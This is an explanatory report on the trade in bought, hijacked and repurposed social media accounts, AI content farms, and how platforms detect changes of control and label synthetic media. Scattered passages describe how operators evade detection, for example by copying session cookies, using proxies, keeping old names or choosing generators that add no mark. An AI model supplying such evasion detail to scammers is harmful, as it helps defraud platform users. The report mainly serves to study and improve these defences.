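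In the listings that Beluri and colleagues collected, the median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account and $759 for a YouTube channel. Investigators have found the largest networks of AI-written Pages on Facebook, and the low price there is no evidence that those networks are bidding for accounts. But many of the Facebook accounts may have had few or no followers, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of what an audience costs.

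### What operators actually do

Operators of the large commercial networks on Facebook mostly act as if audiences are easy to replace, since they create many of their Pages in batches. In October 2026, months after Meta removed 13 such Pages aimed at Australians, the journalist Matthew Elmas reported for the news agency AAP that a foreign operation was still creating new ones (*Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*). He traced an invented quotation, in which the prime minister insulted the commentator Peta Credlin, to the operation.

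Facebook also makes it easier for operators to do without followers, because it shows people many posts from sources they have no connection to. Operators who want followers can buy adverts. In 2024, some AI image Pages paid for adverts that showed Jesus or asked people to like the Page if they respected the US Army, according to 404 Media's *Facebook's Algorithm Is Boosting AI Spam*.

Scammers also pay for reach directly by buying adverts. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in 10% of its 2024 revenue, and estimated internally that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam adverts a day. This spending suggests that many of these advertisers find it worthwhile to pay to reach strangers one advert at a time, whether or not their accounts have followers.

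People buy and repurpose established YouTube channels, and the link between repurposing and AI-generated content is the best evidence that cheap content raises demand for audiences. That evidence is weak because most of the repurposed channels showed no sign of AI content. The data also ends in March 2025, and AI video has improved a great deal since then.

Buyers do not seem to choose channels for their subscribers' interests, since a buyer who wanted a food channel's subscribers would presumably keep posting about food. Some may be paying for the subscriber count, which makes a channel look genuine. Others may want the channel's standing with YouTube, such as its history, place in recommendations, or right to earn advertising money.

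Operators on Facebook also value an account's age and history, apart from its followers. Meta found scripted accounts in Pakistan that had been left to age without any audience, and before Hungary's election a Russian network held back Pages it had created months earlier. Accounts that a platform trusts enough to leave online and recommend may therefore be the scarce resource, since AI can supply them with posts but not with age or history.

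The evidence therefore suggests that followers, at least, are easy to replace for Facebook networks that live on advertising. Buying or stealing an audience can still make sense for scammers, because a few thousand views can repay the price of a channel. Comparing costs and profits works badly for political operators, who may value a reader in Moldova or Mali for reasons that bring in no money.

### What AI has not automated

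Scammers who produce content cheaply still need a way to collect the money. Meta divides a scam into five stages: organising people, devices and payment methods; preparing accounts and domains; making contact and building trust; taking money or data; and laundering the proceeds before starting again. In the first half of 2026, it saw scammers use AI throughout their operations, including to generate web addresses that resemble those of real brands, but found that they had not automated the whole process.

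The bottlenecks were mostly in dealing with the financial system. A scammer needs a business or account that looks convincing and can receive payments. The money then has to move in ways that keep the victim's trust, and somebody has to launder it through a chain of other accounts. The model's A, n and c leave out these fixed costs, and a better image generator does not reduce them. These costs help explain why some scammers ask for gift cards.

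Companies that earn their money from advertising probably have little need to launder it, because real advertisers pay them through ordinary payment channels. They do need an account with an advertising network that will accept their websites, much as buyers of TikTok accounts need identity and tax documents.

The other bottleneck Meta describes is creating accounts in bulk. Platforms have years of experience in detecting the scripts used for this, so operators struggle to expand their networks. Scripts created the 575,000 dormant accounts, but Meta disabled them, apparently before most had been used. E was therefore close to zero, and whoever paid for the accounts lost the whole price.

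Meta has an interest in reporting that its defences still work, and it sees only the operations it catches. As of August 2026 it had not seen threat actors extensively use AI agents, which can plan and carry out many steps on their own, but it thinks defenders' advantage will probably shrink as agents improve. An agent that could register accounts, pass the checks and run hundreds of Pages without supervision would lower the cost of new audiences much further. BeeUp, which has 25 employees, may already be close to that level of automation.

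How long a Page survives also depends on how strictly platforms enforce their rules. Lead Stories cites an August 2025 Indicator article that linked the success of celebrity hoax Pages to Meta's looser moderation. If Pages last longer, both new and old accounts earn more. An operator who had been buying old accounts because new ones disappeared too quickly would have less reason to pay for old ones.

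### Data that would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be actual sale prices from several years before and after image and video generators became good. The comparison would need to use accounts of similar size, age, subject and income, because average prices can change when the mix of accounts for sale changes. Fameswap and the escrow companies hold some of these records. A rise in the price of real followers relative to artificial ones would point to scarcity, while a fall would suggest that new accounts are becoming a good substitute.

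Platforms could answer the question about earnings because they know how many views of each post came from followers, how many came from recommendations, and what they paid the account. Researchers could compare repurposed channels with new ones that posted similar videos in the same month, to see whether the older channels earned the extra 40 cents or so per post needed to recover a $731 purchase price. The comparison would have to include accounts that the platform removed, because leaving them out would make both kinds of channel look more profitable than they are.

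The cost of content is easier to estimate. A content farm's spending on wages and software, together with its number of posts, would replace the 14-cent estimate, and its advertising income per visit would replace the assumed $10 per 1,000. Ngo has already told reporters the number of employees.

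## How platforms detect a change of control

The value of a stolen or bought account depends partly on how long its new operator can use it before the platform steps in. To decide whether to act, a platform needs to know whether someone new controls the account, whether the previous owner agreed, and whether the new use deceives followers. It has to answer each question separately, because a new owner may keep a Page's content the same and an existing owner may change it.

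### Signs that someone new is in control

Logins often provide the earliest evidence of a change of control. A website can record details of a visitor's device and browser, such as screen size and graphics chip, which together form a fingerprint. *SoK* (2025), a review of web tracking research, explains that if someone logs in with a stolen password from a device very different from those the owner has used, the service can ask for further proof, such as a one-time code. Large services combine fingerprints with other signs, such as the visitor's behavior.

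A login from an unfamiliar device or country is weak evidence by itself, because people buy new phones and travel. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026), which deals with business software, proposes comparing each login with that user's normal pattern. This could expose a patient intruder whose logins are slightly odd in several ways but never odd enough to set off an alarm.

A hijacker can avoid such checks by getting the owner to make the change. The Canadian singer Helen Austin, for example, changed the settings on her own Page during a video call. Facebook presumably recorded the Page's usual user logging in and appointing an administrator, as businesses do when they hire someone to run their social media. Thieves who copy a session cookie can also skip the login page, although a service that compares fingerprints throughout a session may still detect them.

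Changes made after a new administrator is appointed are more revealing than the appointment itself. Austin lost her own role within a couple of hours, and other new administrators then joined. A platform could treat that sequence as suspicious, but a buyer also removes the seller at the end of an ordinary sale. On YouTube, a new owner must wait seven days before becoming the primary owner, which makes hijackings easier to distinguish from sales because a hijacker is less likely to wait.

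### Whether the owner agreed

A buyer and a thief can leave nearly the same record on the platform. The clearest difference is that theft victims usually complain, but only after the takeover, and someone who has abandoned an account may never complain. Sellers have no reason to complain, and the platform normally can't see the payment.

Rapid use of an account can suggest a hijacking, since hijackers usually hurry to act before the owner gets it back. YouTube's 24-hour pause on suspected hijackings suits such uncertain evidence, because a real owner who is wrongly flagged loses about a day, whereas they could lose the channel if YouTube terminated it by mistake.

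### Whether the new use deceives followers

Platforms can also look at changes to the account's identity and posts. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, so a platform has to consider several together.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New name and description | A renamed account with no trace of its old identity | A company rebrands, or a person marries |
| Deleted posts | On Twitter, 32% of repurposings and 5% of other name changes | The owner tidies up old posts |
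| Long silence, then activity | State-linked Twitter accounts, though not popular ones | The owner returns to a hobby |
| New subject or language | A Brazilian embroidery channel covering an American trial in English | The owner's interests change |
| Many accounts on one device | The gift-card fraud network in Facebook groups | An agency runs its clients' Pages |

Shared devices reveal connections between accounts regardless of what the accounts post. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes an attack in which fraudsters linked stolen credit cards to fake accounts. The signal that tracked the attack best was an existing check for unusual devices, including ones that several accounts shared, even though it wasn't designed to catch credit card fraud. The same check would be of little use against someone who runs one purchased channel from one laptop.

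### What repurposed YouTube channels have in common

Cuevas and colleagues looked for signs that could help YouTube find repurposed channels. Channels listed on Fameswap changed their handle a median of 28.5 days after listing. The median was 29.3 days for changing both handle and title, and 30 days for changing handle, title and description. They conclude that the edits take place over about 36 hours, and suggest that an automated system could monitor channels for this pattern.

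The 36-hour figure matches the gap between the first and last medians. The researchers visited each channel only about every three days, so they could not have timed the edits on individual channels that precisely. YouTube would have the exact time of each edit and could check whether genuine rebrands follow a different pattern.

Upload history also helped predict repurposing. With the other measured features held constant, each extra year in the age of a channel's oldest visible video was associated with about 36% lower odds of repurposing in the Social Blade sample and about 59% lower odds for Fameswap channels. Channels that uploaded irregularly had higher odds. A 100-day increase in the standard deviation of the gaps between a channel's videos was associated with about 25% higher odds in the Social Blade sample and 65% higher odds for Fameswap channels.

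The subjects of the videos also helped detect repurposing, while subscriber counts and average views were of little use. In both samples, repurposing was associated with AI-generated content, religion, news, children's videos and possible copyright infringement. The researchers think that some operators may use free television programmes and children's videos to build an audience, and that a few of these videos were still online when they collected the data.

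These comparisons involve channels that had already changed identity. They could help YouTube decide which renamed channels to examine first, but they are weaker evidence about which channels someone will repurpose next.

### A classifier for Twitter accounts

Elmas and colleagues built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to detect repurposed accounts. They started with accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed campaigns, because repurposing was common among them and a random sample would have contained almost no cases. For each username change, annotators compared the profile before and after and judged whether the account now seemed to belong to someone else or had been substantially rebranded. They counted a lawyer's profile that became a doctor's under a different name, and an account called "FOR SALE" that was given a person's name, but not a change of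 surname after marriage.

The first version counted the single-character edits needed to turn the old name into the new one and divided by the length of the name. It did the same for the description. Changing "Cat Videos" to "Cat Photos", for example, takes four edits in ten characters, a score of 0.4. The program flagged an account if the scores were above about 0.72 for the name and 0.74 for the description.

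This worked well on the state-linked accounts but produced many false alarms among ordinary popular ones. The researchers therefore hand-labelled accounts that the program had flagged and used some of them to train a better version. They had noticed that honest users who change their whole profile tend to leave a trace of the old one, such as a former username or an email address, so the new version looked for shared words and similar meanings in the old and new profiles.

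In the test on popular accounts, the version that best separated repurposed accounts from the others found 92.7% of the repurposed accounts (its recall), and 92.1% of its flags were correct (its precision). It also flagged 37.4% of the accounts that the annotators had judged not to be repurposed. Precision was still high because about four in five of the test accounts had been repurposed.

The 37.4% applies only to accounts that had already changed their name and description enough for the first version to flag them, so the innocent ones were unusually hard cases. The test also left out accounts that the annotators could not classify, about three in ten of the 1,000 that two of the researchers reviewed together. A platform would find these hard to classify too.

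The researchers ran the classifier on 1.57 million popular accounts active in the first half of 2020. It flagged 106,548 (6.8%) as repurposed, with 180,689 repurposings among them. If 92.1% of those accounts were flagged correctly, about 8,400 were flagged by mistake. The number of mistakes could be higher, because the researchers tested the classifier only on accounts that tweeted in English or Turkish. They recommend that an expert check every flag.

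The researchers also tried to detect a new owner from a change in writing style. This method alone found only 35.5% of the repurposed popular accounts. The researchers had at most a small sample of each account's tweets, so Twitter, which had all of them, might have done better.

### Why it matters which accounts a platform screens

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Cuevas and colleagues checked GPT-4o's decisions by hand and found that it had wrongly flagged 4.9% of the channels that had not been repurposed and missed 3.8% of those that had.

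The Social Blade sample had about 1.4 million channels, of which roughly 3,420 were repurposed in three months. If YouTube screened all of them with the same error rates, it would correctly flag about 3,290 channels and wrongly flag about 68,400, or 4.9% of the other 1,396,580. Only about 5% of the flagged channels would have been repurposed.

If YouTube first set aside every channel that had kept its handle, 10,200 channels would remain, including the same 3,420 repurposed ones. The classifier would still find about 3,290 of those, but it could wrongly flag at most 6,780 others.

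| Channels screened | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.4 million | 3,290 | 68,400 | about 5% |
| The 10,200 that changed handle | 3,290 | 330 | about 91% |

To reach 91% precision while screening every channel, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one ordinary channel in 4,200. At an error rate of 4.9%, screening all 68 million channels on Social Blade would produce more than three million false alarms, too many for people to review carefully.

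The researchers measured the error rates only on channels that had changed their handle. The first row of the table assumes that the same rates apply to other channels, which may not be true. GPT-4o would probably make far fewer mistakes on channels that kept the same handle and title, because by definition those had not been repurposed. The 5% figure is a better guide to methods that rely on a less clear-cut signal, such as a shift in subject.

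Operators could evade a check for renamed channels by keeping the old name, although it might make the new videos look out of place. Even a correct flag shows only that the channel's identity changed, not that the new content is harmful.

### Comparing an account with its own past

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tested a method that does not depend on names. They turned each Twitter account's history into a string of symbols, with T for a tweet, r for a retweet, p for a reply and dots for long pauses. A second string recorded whether each post contained text, links, hashtags or pictures. They then cut the strings into sessions and measured how much each session differed from the one before.

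One of their measures relies on file compression. A computer can compress two sessions with similar patterns into little more space than one would take, but sessions with little in common need much more. The researchers summarised each account's changes in 20 numbers and trained a program to recognise manipulation from them. An account that becomes active after months of silence, or moves from personal posts to a stream of links, would stand out even if it did not resemble a known scam.

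Genuine users mostly changed a little from session to session, while some bots hardly changed and others changed drastically. Accounts in the same influence operation tended to change in similar ways. Across 32 past operations, the method had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for the best of three established methods.

The test used equal numbers of campaign accounts and ordinary ones, so precision would be lower on a platform where campaign accounts are rarer. Judging by the published figures, the method appears to have wrongly flagged about 11% of ordinary accounts. If one account in 100 belonged to a campaign, only about one flag in 13 would be correct.

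*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that bot detectors often seem more accurate than they are because researchers test them against randomly chosen users. It recommends testing them against harmless users who post as often as bots do, and on data from later years, since detectors often fail when operators change their personas.

An account with a long genuine history is harder to catch. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, studied 12,064 Reddit users, including 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency. A program that learned how each user chose between starting threads, commenting and replying had an F1 score of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a program that analysed the text. With only a user's first three actions, the best behaviour program scored 91.4% and the text program 74.2%.

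The researchers then simulated hijackings by creating histories that began like an ordinary user's and continued like a troll's. When the ordinary part made up 10% of the history, detection from behaviour was still slightly better than detection from text, at 90.1% to 88.1%. When it made up half, the two were about equal, at 86.1% and 86.6%, and the behaviour program's results varied more. A buyer who wants to avoid this kind of detection therefore has a reason to choose an account with plenty of genuine activity. If a platform knew the date of a suspected change of hands, it could reduce the problem by analysing only the activity after it.

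### Meta's case for behavioural detection

Meta argued in December 2025, and again in August 2026, that its defences remained robust against operators who use AI. It reasons that because it looks for suspicious behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, a more convincing picture or comment does not help an operator escape detection. One of its systems, Deep Entity Classification, uses machine learning to analyse what accounts do and how they connect to one another, and can detect rapid friend requests, unusual posting and coordinated actions.

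The gift-card network is good evidence for this view. Its AI-generated pictures looked like ordinary posts, but many of its accounts shared devices and its captions contained coded strings, neither of which a better image generator would have hidden.

The dormant accounts from Pakistan are weaker evidence, because Meta had almost no behaviour to judge them by. The operator could have avoided the impossible Hindi names by asking a language model for realistic ones. The unusual signals at registration may be harder to disguise, but if an operator fixed both problems, the accounts might not attract attention until someone started using them.

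Independent research partly supports Meta. Ariyarathne and colleagues also tested their method on a network of 1,140 Twitter bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. Their method had an F1 score of 0.94, and a simpler one that looks for accounts retweeting the same posts had 0.99. The AI-written text did not hide the coordination, but these bots followed and promoted one another heavily, which a more careful operator might avoid.

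According to *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of coordinated channels on Telegram, language models make it easy to avoid obvious signs such as many accounts posting the same text. It cites a simulation called BotSim, in which detectors trained on older data became less accurate against bots run by a language model. This result is a bigger problem for outside researchers' tools than for Meta's, because Meta has information they lack, such as device records.

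Operators can also hide technical traces. An Iranian network that targeted Nigeria and South Africa used proxies, which conceal where a connection comes from, and devices with no link to its other accounts. Meta still caught this network, but its evidence covers only the networks it caught and cannot show how many others behaved normally enough to escape detection.

The method works less well when an owner willingly sells one established account. There may be no cluster of devices, burst of registrations or complaint from the owner, and a new country or administrator might be the only trace. YouTube removed repurposed Fameswap channels no more often than other listed ones, which could mean that it did not notice the changes or saw no reason to act on them.

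Some evidence exists only outside the platform. Meta removed more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts, mostly from Ghana and Nigeria, that promoted fake investments and money transfer services to West Africans abroad. The scammers used these accounts mostly for preparation and moved their targets to other websites and private messages. Meta found the network by investigating email addresses from the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an American organisation that collects information on fraud against older people. A platform trying to detect account sales has a similar problem, because buyers and sellers can agree terms on Telegram and pay through an escrow company.

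### What outsiders can see

Researchers and journalists can see public names, posts and follower counts. On Facebook, they can also see a Page's old names and its administrators' countries. Only the platform can see logins, devices and who appointed each administrator, so outsiders can often establish that an account changed its identity but rarely that someone new controls it.

Detecting a change of control also requires a record of the account from before the change. The Wayback Machine had old copies of fewer than one in five of the Fameswap channels that Cuevas and colleagues studied, and of about 28% of the repurposed Social Blade channels. YouTube had approved the team for its research programme, but the access key did not work until after the study period, so the researchers collected public information with other tools. With only two snapshots of each Social Blade channel, they would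 have missed any video uploaded and deleted in between.

Deletions cause similar problems on other platforms. Reddit named 944 accounts it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency, but when Schneider and colleagues looked them up, 797 had no visible activity, and only 99 of the others had enough activity for the study. Elmas and colleagues point out that an operator can also repurpose accounts after a campaign, which removes the evidence before researchers know to look for it.

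Schneider and colleagues report that platforms have been restricting access to user activity data, which makes it harder for others to check detection methods. The list Reddit published in 2018 is still the only one of its kind for that site. The platforms' own classifiers may be much better than the published ones, but outsiders have no labelled data to measure their error rates. The Twitter data that Elmas and colleagues used ends in June 2020, and the Reddit data ends in 2018, so neither test included accounts run with current language models.

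## How platforms detect and label synthetic media

Platforms can examine a file as well as the account that posted it. They can label an image or video if they can tell that it came from an AI tool. They learn this from data the tool attached, from software that analyses the file, or from the person who uploaded it.

### Provenance data

Some AI image and video generators write a note into each file saying that AI produced it. OpenAI and Google follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A platform that reads the note can add a label automatically.

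A platform may miss the marker that an AI generator adds to a file if the platform checks for a different format. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator puts its marker in ordinary photo metadata rather than in C2PA, a format for recording a file's origin. Instagram seems to read only ordinary photo metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest reads both, but it missed Google's more complex version of C2PA.

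The Oversight Board, which rules on Meta's moderation decisions, pointed out in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) that some generators never attach a note identifying their output as AI-generated, and that anyone can remove such a note.

A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself, which makes it harder to remove. Google's watermark is SynthID, which OpenAI has also adopted. Meta uses its own, Content Seal. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, reports that Google's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

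Each public detector usually covers only one company's files. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked 13 AI companies and found that seven had no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. An operator can also choose a generator that adds no mark.

### Classifiers

Platforms can use a classifier to estimate the probability that AI made a file, without cooperation from the generator's developer. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, which appeared in summer 2026, looks for statistical traces common in AI video. It scores each frame and then the whole video.

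Social media video is hard to classify because platforms compress it, which may remove the fine detail that a classifier relies on. Nvidia says its signals survive compression and re-encoding. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with a demo version but did not publish an error rate, so the main support for the claim is still Nvidia's own statement.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports that detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones, and also did well on genuine videos, including news clips downloaded from the internet. But most missed AI edits to real photographs, including a picture of an arrested woman that the White House had altered. A platform using such tools would wrongly flag few genuine posts but let many fakes through.

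It is unclear how much platforms rely on classifiers. YouTube uses an "internal system" alongside C2PA metadata and signals from its own AI tools, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of labelling under EU law. When the Oversight Board examined Meta's process, Meta could automatically label only still images, and only by reading their metadata.

### Disclosure by the uploader

Platforms can also ask uploaders to disclose synthetic media. TikTok and YouTube have rules on declaring realistic AI content, and Meta requires uploaders to declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, though Instagram's requirement does not cover images.

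Disclosure works only if the uploader is honest. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook Page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly live from Haifa. The Page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views. Six people reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it. Meta's systems could not label videos automatically, and the uploader had not declared the use of AI. Meta's Oversight Board pointed out that someone running a fake news Page is unlikely to do so. Meta told the Board that it penalises people only for repeated failures to disclose, and only when a case reaches its internal teams.

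### What copying does to the evidence

Operators often take material from elsewhere, and each copy can remove some of the evidence.

| Evidence | Re-encoding (saving a new, compressed copy) | Screenshot | Downloading and reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Often lost | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Lost if any app along the way removes it |
| Watermark | Designed to survive, but heavy compression can destroy it | May survive | Stays unless someone crops or edits the file heavily |
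| Classifier | Less detail to analyse | A video becomes a single still | Little change, apart from any new compression |
| Uploader's disclosure | No effect on the original post | Does not carry over to a new post | Lost unless the new uploader also discloses |

The Haifa video seems to have started on TikTok. Weeks later, the Board still found several versions of it on Meta's platforms, none with a label. Fact-checkers had rated a very similar video false, but Meta copies such ratings only to identical or nearly identical posts. The text laid over the Haifa video may have prevented a match.

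### How often platforms label AI posts

In October 2025 and again in March 2026, Indicator tested Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube by posting images and videos it had made with mainstream AI tools.

Other researchers have studied AI posts that were already online. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) collected TikTok posts in two rounds. For a month, AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* followed 354 TikTok accounts that mostly posted AI content, in 20 languages. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026) measured how much AI-generated misinformation carried a visible label.

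| Audit | What it covered | Share with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* | AI posts on TikTok | 42%, then 59% |
| AI Forensics | Over 43,000 posts, mostly AI-made, on TikTok | 45% of AI content |
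| Science Feedback | AI-generated misinformation on several platforms | 16.5% |

Indicator's test should have been easy for platforms, since its files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have all promised to mark their output. According to IPTC, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI's tools, so much of the remaining gap seems to come from incompatible formats, which the companies could fix. The low rate for misinformation is more worrying, because people who want to deceive are the least likely to disclose AI use or keep the metadata.

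In the two TikTok studies, creators had added nearly all of the labels. AI Forensics found that TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38% of the content. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* found only one label that the platform had added, although TikTok had reported labelling over four million AI videos within a year.

Viewers may also miss existing labels. YouTube shows some only in a video's description, and Meta's often appear only after the viewer expands the post's text. Meta also labels some adverts made with its own AI tools, but the label may be inside a menu, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). Scammers who make a deepfake elsewhere and advertise it from a stolen Page would not trigger that label.

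Platforms must file a reason in an EU database when they restrict a post. From January 2025 to September 2026, 9.31% of Instagram's filings concerned synthetic media, and Instagram removed or demoted nearly all of that content. The filings do not show how much synthetic media Instagram missed.

### Two videos that Meta left up

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two AI-generated videos from Facebook. In the first case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), a user posted a video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rapes by refugees. It looked realistic, but the sound did not quite match her face. The councillor and another person reported it and then appealed, but no human reviewed their complaints.

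When the Board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rules and did not need a label. In its page on the case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), Meta argued that the video seemed intended as comedy and was therefore unlikely to mislead the public.

A majority of the Board found that the video accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes, which broke Meta's rule on hateful conduct. Without that violation, the majority would have left the video up with a "High Risk AI" label. Only Meta's internal policy teams can apply this label, and it does not lower a post in people's feeds. A minority saw the video as political speech about the councillor's supposed views. On labelling, one minority preferred the milder "AI Info" label, while another thought the harm justified removal, partly because Meta applies few labels in practice.

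Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes the other video. Someone had altered a news interview with a young woman who volunteered for a women's health campaign. In the altered version, she claimed to hold an official health post and gave fitness advice while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" did not cover inventing a person's words or actions. The Board found that the video broke the rules on bullying and harassment.

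The Board ordered both removals because of what the videos showed, not because AI had made them. It also called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Meta had 60 days to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security* (Kitson, 2026) lists several of these, including showing "High Risk" posts lower in feeds, putting a warning screen in front of some AI content, and punishing accounts that repeatedly spread misleading AI material.

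Meta has also left up AI content when the complaint had little to do with deception. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, found many Facebook accounts dedicated to nearly photorealistic AI videos of coaches touching young female athletes in abusive ways, including some who looked like teenagers. Meta told users who reported the videos that they did not violate its standards, then reversed its decision when Futurism, which published the story, followed up. An AI label would not have addressed these complaints.

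### Why a label does not reveal a takeover

A label describes how a post was made and doesn't show who controls the Page. Platforms allow most AI content, so a Page that was never hijacked may be full of labelled pictures. A hijacker can avoid labels by posting real footage, as scammers did when they rebroadcast genuine recordings of celebrities on stolen YouTube channels.

The Haifa case shows the value of investigating the account that posted a video. Meta looked into the Page only after the Board asked who was behind it. Meta then disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one for artificially increasing engagement, and one because its owner had another disabled account. This removed the Page and the video. Until then, the Page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta payment programme. The Board concluded that enforcing the rules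 on behaviour could have prevented the harm. It did not find that anyone had hijacked or bought the Page.

### Whether a sudden rise in AI content is a warning sign

AI content can be a strong clue that a particular Page has been hijacked. When hijackers took over the photography competition's Page, strange AI images replaced its contest news. But a platform searching for takeovers would have to check millions of accounts, and many legitimate owners post AI content too.

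The video-editing company Kapwing found that 59% of the videos TikTok showed to new accounts were low-quality AI material, three times the rate on YouTube, according to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. More than 65% of the accounts in the AI Forensics study dated from early 2025, so most of their operators had apparently started new accounts to post AI content instead of taking over old ones.

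The YouTube figures from Cuevas and colleagues give a rough idea of how many false alarms to expect if AI content is treated as a sign that a channel has changed identity. Of 100,000 channels, about 250 would change identity in three months, and about 17 of those would have AI content. About 2,200 of the channels that kept their identity would also have AI content, so fewer than one in 100 channels with AI content would have changed identity.

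That calculation is based on whether an account has any AI content at all. A sudden rise compared with the account's own past should be a better sign, especially soon after a change of administrator or name, but Cuevas and colleagues did not measure it. A platform would also need reliable detection to measure the rise accurately. If it caught only a third of AI posts, as TikTok did in Indicator's test, a jump from none to 60% would look like a jump to 20%. When a platform improves its detection, for example by starting to read a new metadata format, the share of labelled posts may rise on many accounts at once, even though their owners have changed nothing.

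### What labels do to viewers

Labels seem to have little effect on whether people react to or share AI posts. Tubefilter (2026) cites two 2025 studies. One found that labels did not significantly change how users engaged with content. In the other, labels that simply disclosed the use of AI had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with a post, though people may behave differently when scrolling through their own feeds. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* also found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, but creators who label their videos may make different videos from those who don't.

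A label on a synthetic picture could reduce belief without changing the number of shares, because people can engage with a picture they don't believe. Someone may share a picture they know is synthetic because they find it funny, or comment on one they stopped believing after seeing its label.

Followers of a captured Page may also respond to labels differently from strangers. Someone who has trusted a Page for years might ignore a small label on its posts, or might pay more attention to it because it is unexpected. Researchers could test this by showing people the same AI image with and without a label, on a Page they follow and on one they have never seen, and asking whether they believe it.

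## What platforms and governments do, and with what effect

Platforms can label a picture to show how it was made. They can also give followers information about the account, such as its earlier names and the country its administrators work from.

### Old names and locations on Facebook and Reddit

Facebook has shown the main country of a Page's managers since 2018. In *Making Pages and Accounts More Transparent* (2020), the company said it would also show a location on every post from Pages and Instagram accounts with large audiences. The locations and the log of old names helped investigators trace the Vietnamese networks.

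Followers have to open a Page's details to find its old names. According to *Media support*, an undated copy of a Facebook help page, the company can take up to three days to review a new name, and the owner then can't change it again for seven days. Facebook says only that it "may" notify people who like the Page during that week. A notice would reach those who don't check the details. The review should be a bigger obstacle for a hijacker than for a buyer, who has time to wait, but the people who hijacked the photography competition's Page still managed to rename it.

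These measures have not kept large foreign networks off Facebook. The Dutch-language Pages run from Vietnam grew while Facebook was publishing their administrators' locations.

Reddit doesn't let users rename their accounts, Elmas and colleagues reported, so someone who buys an account has to keep a name that may not suit the new purpose. The rule doesn't protect subreddits, which can get new moderators and keep their names, as r/TechPhilippines did.

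### What happened when X showed locations

In November 2025 X added an "About this account" panel to users' profiles. It shows the country or region where X thinks the account operates, how many times the username has changed, and whether the user may be hiding their location with a VPN. Followers cannot learn from a count of username changes what the account used to be.

People immediately used X's new location feature to check political accounts. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) describes a pro-Trump account with an American flag in its name and more than 50,000 followers that appeared to be run from Nigeria. The account @American appeared to be in Pakistan. Several accounts supposedly run by Trump-supporting women appeared to be in Thailand, and some soon vanished.

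The panel also contained mistakes, such as placing the American author Hank Green in Japan (Fortune, 2025). X stopped showing where accounts had been created because that information was unreliable for older accounts. Fortune found no evidence that foreign states were behind the newly exposed accounts.

*Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the effect. The researchers chose 8,200 politically engaged accounts that had claimed to be in the United States before the panel appeared. X's information contradicted that claim for half of the accounts and confirmed it for the other half. They compared how the two groups' posting changed from seven weeks before the launch to 14 weeks after it, so that news events affecting both groups would cancel out.

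The contradicted accounts cut their posts and replies by 13.1% relative to the others. Activity fell by 29.2% among accounts that X placed in Africa and by 24.4% among those in Asia, but it did not fall significantly among those in Europe, where an American is more likely to have moved. It fell by 21.8% among accounts that had changed their username, compared with 8.3% among those that had not. A changed username is the study's closest measure of a repurposed account, although many people change theirs for ordinary reasons.

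The average number of reposts and replies per post did not change measurably. Chuai and colleagues think few people saw the panel, because X puts it on the profile page rather than beside each post. Existing followers may also have liked the posts enough not to care. The panel therefore seems to discourage operators more than it warns followers.

The effect on operators may fade. The study measured accounts whose owners had chosen a false location before anyone could check it. Buyers now know that X will show a country, so they could choose an account whose followers expect that country, or use a VPN and accept the warning.

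Before the launch, the contradicted accounts posted more about scams and cryptocurrency than the confirmed ones, but they were no more partisan. Many of their operators probably wanted money, which platforms can withhold.

### Who gets paid

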